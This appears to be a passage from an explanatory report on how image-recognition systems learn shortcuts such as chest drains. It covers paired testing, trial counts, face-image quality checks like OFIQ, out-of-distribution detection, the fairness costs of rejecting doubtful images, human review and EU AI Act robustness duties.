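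The model's improvement on several outside collections is good evidence that it relied less on drains. But the same detector labelled the drains for both training and these tests. If it missed small drains in the outside collections, some images in the "no drain" groups would still contain one. The agent also made several changes at once, so it is unclear whether balancing, adversarial training or something else helped most.

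The model relied less on drains but was still not safe to use alone. At the recommended threshold, it found only 68% of the pneumothoraces in images without drains. The agent recommended this threshold in its user guide to limit false alarms, even though the same guide described a missed pneumothorax as more harmful. After trying the system, three of six doctors said such models needed extensive outside testing before clinical use.

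### Traits that nobody listed

In the coding experiment, the doctor supplied the idea that the method depended on. Zhao and colleagues warn that even experienced doctors can find shortcuts hard to recognise. They suggest that agents could search for shortcuts before development begins, but they did not test this.

As with edits to a single cue, balancing a listed trait can make an unlisted one more misleading. Suppose that, in the balancing example with 2,000 X-rays, a portable scanner took 80% of the images that show a pneumothorax without a drain, but only 20% of the images in each other group. Before balancing, the portable scanner accounts for 35% of the images with a pneumothorax and 20% of those without, so its traces in an image multiply the odds of a pneumothorax by 1.75. Balancing removes the drain shortcut, but it also triples the weight of the group with many portable images. The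 scanner's shares become 50% and 20%, which raises the factor to 2.5.

Group DRO can also leave failures on an unlisted trait uncorrected, because it averages the loss within each group. If 5% of a group's images show the trait and the network gets 60% of them wrong, those errors add only three percentage points to the group's error rate. Another group may still have a higher loss and receive the extra weight.

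Some methods do not need trait labels during training. "Just train twice" first trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. If the first network relied on a shortcut, in many of those images the shortcut will point to the wrong answer, whether or not anyone has noticed the shortcut. But the method also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled images. Developers still have to choose how much extra weight to give, and Kina and Petersen made such choices with validation images whose drain status they knew.

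## Testing before use and rejecting doubtful images

Augmentation and better datasets leave some weaknesses in place, including any that nobody has thought of. Developers therefore need to test a system before use and give it a way to reject images it would probably get wrong.

### Testing the same subject twice

A paired test compares the same subject with and without a trait and keeps everything else constant. Examples are the tests in which scale bars were added to pictures of moles and a mannequin crossed the road in different outfits.

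Suppose a developer photographs 500 people twice at a passport gate, once with safety goggles and once without. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Accepted without goggles | Rejected without goggles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with goggles | 425 | 5 |
| Rejected with goggles | 30 | 40 |

The gate wrongly rejects 70 people with goggles (14%) and 45 without (9%), a difference of 5 percentage points. The difference comes only from the 35 people whose result changed. With *b* as the number rejected only with goggles, *c* as the number rejected only without them, and *n* as the number of people, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its margin of error at 95% confidence is about

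1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

or 2.3 points. If the developer had instead photographed 500 people with goggles and 500 other people without, the same error rates would have a margin of 3.9 points. It would take about 1,500 people in each group to match the precision of the paired test.

Half of the people should wear the goggles first, so that a change in the light or practice at facing the camera isn't mistaken for an effect of the goggles. A second photograph without goggles shows how often the result changes between two photographs taken without them.

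Drawing goggles onto the photographs would keep everything else the same, but it would leave out reflections and have the same limits as NIST's drawn masks. For a chest drain, developers could compare X-rays of the same patient from shortly before and after doctors insert it, although the drain would not be the only difference because the treatment also changes the lung.

### How many trials a claim needs

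If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who has seen none can rule out, at 95% confidence, every failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a limit of 1%.

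These numbers hold only if each trial provides new information. If a developer photographs 30 people ten times each, and each person's ten photographs always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials. Failure rates of up to 9.5% then remain possible. The same limit applies to each trait if the developer splits 300 independent trials equally among ten traits.

A test can also be too small to find a difference between groups. Executive Gov (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to keep monitoring its face recognition and face capture systems because its test could detect only differences of 5% or more. If a gate wrongly rejected 1% of one group and 4% of another, such a test could easily miss the difference, even though the second group would be wrongly rejected four times as often.

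### Checks for named defects

Once a system is in use, software can catch bad images in three common ways. It can look for specific defects such as closed eyes or blur, measure how much the image differs from the training images for any reason, or use the recognition model's own confidence. If the image fails the check, the system abstains, meaning it gives no answer and either requests a new image or sends the existing one to a person.

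Naming the defect often lets the person in front of the camera correct it. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives the example of software that tells a passport applicant to close their mouth, face forward or remove their glasses.

NIST tests how well algorithms detect such defects. The table shows the best and worst results from the April 2024 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, by Yang, Grother and colleagues. NIST has tested more algorithms since then.

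| Defect | Images | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 279 | Share of glasses detected | 100% | 73.7% |
| Head turned to the side | 6,267 | Average error in the angle | 6.3° | 54.7° |
| Covered face | 30 | Average error in the share covered | 6 points | 26 points |
| Motion blur | 6,000 | Rank correlation with the true amount | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Eleven of the twelve algorithms that checked for glasses found at least 98% of them. False alarms are harder to judge because the published proportions imply that only 24 of the 279 photographs showed people without glasses. Five algorithms raised no false alarms on these 24, but by the formula above, their true false alarm rate could still be 12%. Five others raised three each.

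The worst result for head angle is partly due to the scoring, because Yang and colleagues counted an error of 45° whenever an algorithm found no face. Some developers had also confused left and right. The researchers matched a computer model of a head to the pose in each of 288 photographs, and the best average error on that set was 2.9°. The reference angles can also be wrong. In March 2024, NIST had to add 10° to all the angles in one set of photographs of people looking up or down.

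The results for covered faces come from only 30 photographs, so they are a rough guide. For motion blur, nine of the eleven algorithms had a rank correlation above 0.8, meaning that they usually gave blurrier photographs a worse score. But the blur was artificial, and ranking photographs correctly does not show which ones are too blurred to use.

This test also helped to prepare an international standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, which defines how software should measure the quality of a face photograph. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) covers factors related to the camera, including sharpness, exposure and compression, and to the person, including head pose, a covered mouth and head coverings. It also defines a unified quality score for the whole photograph. The reference implementation is OFIQ, a free program developed for Germany's Federal Office for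 Information Security. The standard is being revised, and OFIQ's developers are considering better treatment of motion blur for the next version.

### Poor photographs that still match

A photograph can have a defect and still be good enough for recognition. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes a test of whether quality scores predict recognition failures. NIST compares airport arrival photographs with application photographs and sets the threshold so that 15 accurate face recognition algorithms have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. It then discards the 1% of arrival photographs with the lowest quality scores. The FNMR would fall to zero if the scores predicted failure perfectly, but some photographs with good scores still fail to match.

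The scores are improving slowly. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported in September 2025 that algorithms submitted as early as 2022 still ranked in the top five in several categories.

Operators have reported conflicting results on the usefulness of OFIQ's unified score. According to Biometric Update's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, DHS tested it with 16 commercial face recognition systems, which recognised many photographs that OFIQ had rated very low. Rejecting photographs by their score did not substantially reduce errors, and retaking a photograph did not always improve quality enough to be worth the trouble. The score was more promising for choosing the best of several photographs.

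The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, evaluated OFIQ on 32 million images. A threshold of 25 removed a disproportionate number of the photographs that caused problems, but it would also reject 23.7% of the active enrolment photographs, about 90% of which were usable.

eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, had better results. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that OFIQ predicted the accuracy of the agency's face matching system significantly better than a quality tool from the system's supplier did. The three organisations used different photographs and matching systems, so their results need not conflict. An operator has to test the quality check together with the recognition system it will use, because a better recognition system can make an old threshold needlessly strict.

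### Detecting unfamiliar images

A list of named defects cannot cover everything that might appear in an image. A detector for unfamiliar images works without such a list, for example by measuring how far an image's embedding is from those of the training images.

Another common measure is the energy, which uses a classifier's label scores before the last step rescales them to sum to one. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) gives the formula as

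*E*(*x*) = −log Σ exp(*fᵢ*(*x*)),

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the score for label *i*, and a lower energy means a more familiar image. Suppose one image gets scores of 7, 6 and 6 for three labels, and another gets 2, 1 and 1. After rescaling, the top label has a probability of 58% in both cases. But the energies are −7.6 and −2.6, so the second image counts as less familiar. Its features provided weaker evidence for every label.

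These detectors are poorly suited to disruptive traits because of how researchers define the task. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes images of new classes from images of known classes that look different because of lighting, style or quality. By convention, a detector should flag only the new classes, since the classifier should handle the rest. Under this rule, the detector should let through a masked face or a blurred bicycle. A good score on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop such images.

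Some benchmarks include altered images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" version that counts these images as familiar, which makes it harder to separate familiar images from new classes. A detector that rejected every blurred bicycle would do badly on this benchmark, even if the classifier misclassified them all.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined detectors for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Flipped pictures of the familiar categories scored closer to ordinary pictures than pictures of butterflies or handwritten digits did. The detectors could still separate most unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones, but their scores were a poor guide to why a picture was unfamiliar. A system with only this score could not determine whether to request another photograph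 or report that the object was not on its list.

Outlier exposure trains a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that this often lowers accuracy on altered images of known classes. The paper argues that many users would prefer a model that handles noisy images, or images from another hospital, to one that only flags them. This argument is strong when the altered image still contains enough evidence to classify it, but it does not apply to a face that a scarf hides completely.

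### When confidence stays high

The simplest check uses the scores a classifier already produces for each label, so it needs no extra software. The system can abstain whenever the highest rescaled score is below a threshold such as 80%.

Rejecting doubtful images works only if confidence falls when errors become more likely. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100C, which contains corrupted versions of tiny pictures in 100 categories. In both a convolutional network and a transformer, the score for the top category stayed high for clean and corrupted pictures, however severe the corruption, so it was a poor way to tell them apart. Scores that drew on several layers of the network separated them better as the corruption got stronger. The most consistent method was trained on labelled examples of the images it had to detect,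 which developers don't have when they cannot predict the unusual trait.

The experiment measured whether confidence could be used to identify corrupted pictures, which is not quite the same as identifying errors. If a network still recognises a slightly noisy picture, its confidence should stay high. But severe corruption causes many errors, so if confidence hardly changes, it is probably a poor way to detect them.

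Shortcuts are even harder for this check to catch because they can make the model more confident. In the invented chest drain example, the model gave a patient a 67% probability of a pneumothorax based on the lungs alone, but 86% with a drain in the image. An 80% threshold would send the scan to a doctor at 67% and accept the model's answer at 86%, although the drain doesn't show whether air remains in the chest. The scan is neither damaged nor unfamiliar, so the other two checks would probably accept it too.

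Asking a vision-language model how reliable it is may not help much either, as Kim and Moon's comparison suggests.

### What rejection does to each group

Suppose a trait occurs in 5% of images, and the system gets 20% of these wrong but only 1% of the rest. A check rejects 80% of images with the trait and 2% of those without it. For 10,000 images, one per person, these invented rates give:

| | With the trait | Without the trait | All |
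|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Errors without the check | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Rejected by the check | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Accepted | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Errors among accepted images | 20 | 93 | 113 |

The error rate among accepted images falls from 1.95% to about 1.2%. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as a reduction of more than a third.

However, the check rejects people with the trait 40 times as often as everyone else. The system would have given correct answers for 320 of the 400 people with the trait who are rejected. The share of people with the trait who get a correct automatic answer falls from 80% to 16%, while for everyone else it falls only from 99% to 97%. The 100 people with the trait who pass the check still face an error rate of 20%, unless the rejected images happen to be the most difficult ones.

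Whether to reject doubtful images depends on how much harm an error does compared with a rejection. At a passport gate, a traveller goes to a staffed desk whether the system wrongly rejects them or their photograph fails a quality check, so the check helps little unless it tells them how to take a better photograph. The check is more useful when the photograph will be stored as the reference for years of comparisons, because one bad picture could cause many failures. Rejection can also be worthwhile for chest X-rays, because a wrong "no pneumothorax" result might delay treatment, whereas a rejected image goes to a radiologist.

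A car keeps moving when its software rejects a doubtful image, so it also needs a safe response, such as slowing down. Slowing down too often creates other risks.

### People who cannot remove the trait

Asking people to take off their sunglasses solves the problem for most of them. ISO/IEC 29794-5 also lists injuries, scars and skin conditions among the characteristics that affect the quality of a face photograph. Nobody can remove these at a gate so, as with masks, a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. Religious head coverings, medical dressings and wheelchairs can be removed only in theory.

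Quality checks can also reject people for traits that are not defects. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found that most of the standard's measures gave similar results for all skin tones, but that darker skin tended to get lower scores for average brightness and dynamic range, the spread between dark and light. IDEMIA (2024) reported that OFIQ's unified score would discard at least twice as many photographs of women as of men. The largest collection in its test had 8 million images, but IDEMIA sells face recognition software and used its own collections, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

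A service has several ways to reduce the burden:

- It can improve the capture, for example with better lighting or a camera that adjusts to a seated person's height.
- It can store an extra reference photograph, such as one taken after an operation that changed the face.
- It can offer another means of identification, such as a fingerprint, a code or a document check.
- It can let people go straight to a member of staff without having to fail first.

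An alternative is fair only if it takes about as long and is open at the same hours. Suppose the gate takes 20 seconds and the staffed desk ten minutes. At the rejection rates in the example, people with the trait would need about eight minutes on average and everyone else about half a minute. Operators should therefore measure waiting times for each group as well as error rates. DHS examined time in its tests, and Executive Gov reports that people aged 61 and over took a few seconds longer than others.

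### When a person makes the decision

Sending rejected images to a person helps only if that person makes fewer errors on them than the system would. In the example, the system would have got 82 of the 590 rejected images wrong, or 14%. If reviewers get 5% wrong, they make about 30 errors, and the total falls from 195 to about 143. If they get more than 14% wrong, the service becomes less accurate than it would be without the check and review. Reviewers also never see the 113 errors among the accepted images.

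People have the clearest advantage over software when an image is unusual but still contains the evidence, as with the rotated objects described earlier. The advantage is much smaller when a scarf or blur has removed the evidence, because people see the same pixels as the software. A reviewer then needs new information, such as another photograph, an earlier X-ray or a conversation with the traveller.

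Reviewers who see the system's answer first may simply agree with it, so an operator can ask them to record their own answer before showing them the system's. The operator can also mix in images with known answers to measure how often reviewers are wrong. Reviewers need the power to stop any action that would follow from the system's answer. At Kenwood High School, police came even though staff had already cancelled the alert.

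### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems classified as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions for use will have to state their accuracy. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise within the system or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, which could include a staffed desk or a second sensor.

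Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and does not list traits such as masks or drains. A provider therefore has to decide which traits to test and justify that choice. A low average error rate would be weak evidence of robustness if the provider had not separately tested people who have scars or use wheelchairs.

The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Software that reads chest X-rays will therefore usually have to comply from August 2028. The list of high-risk biometric uses does not include systems that only confirm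 a claimed identity, as many passport gates do, and separate vehicle legislation sets the requirements for cars.
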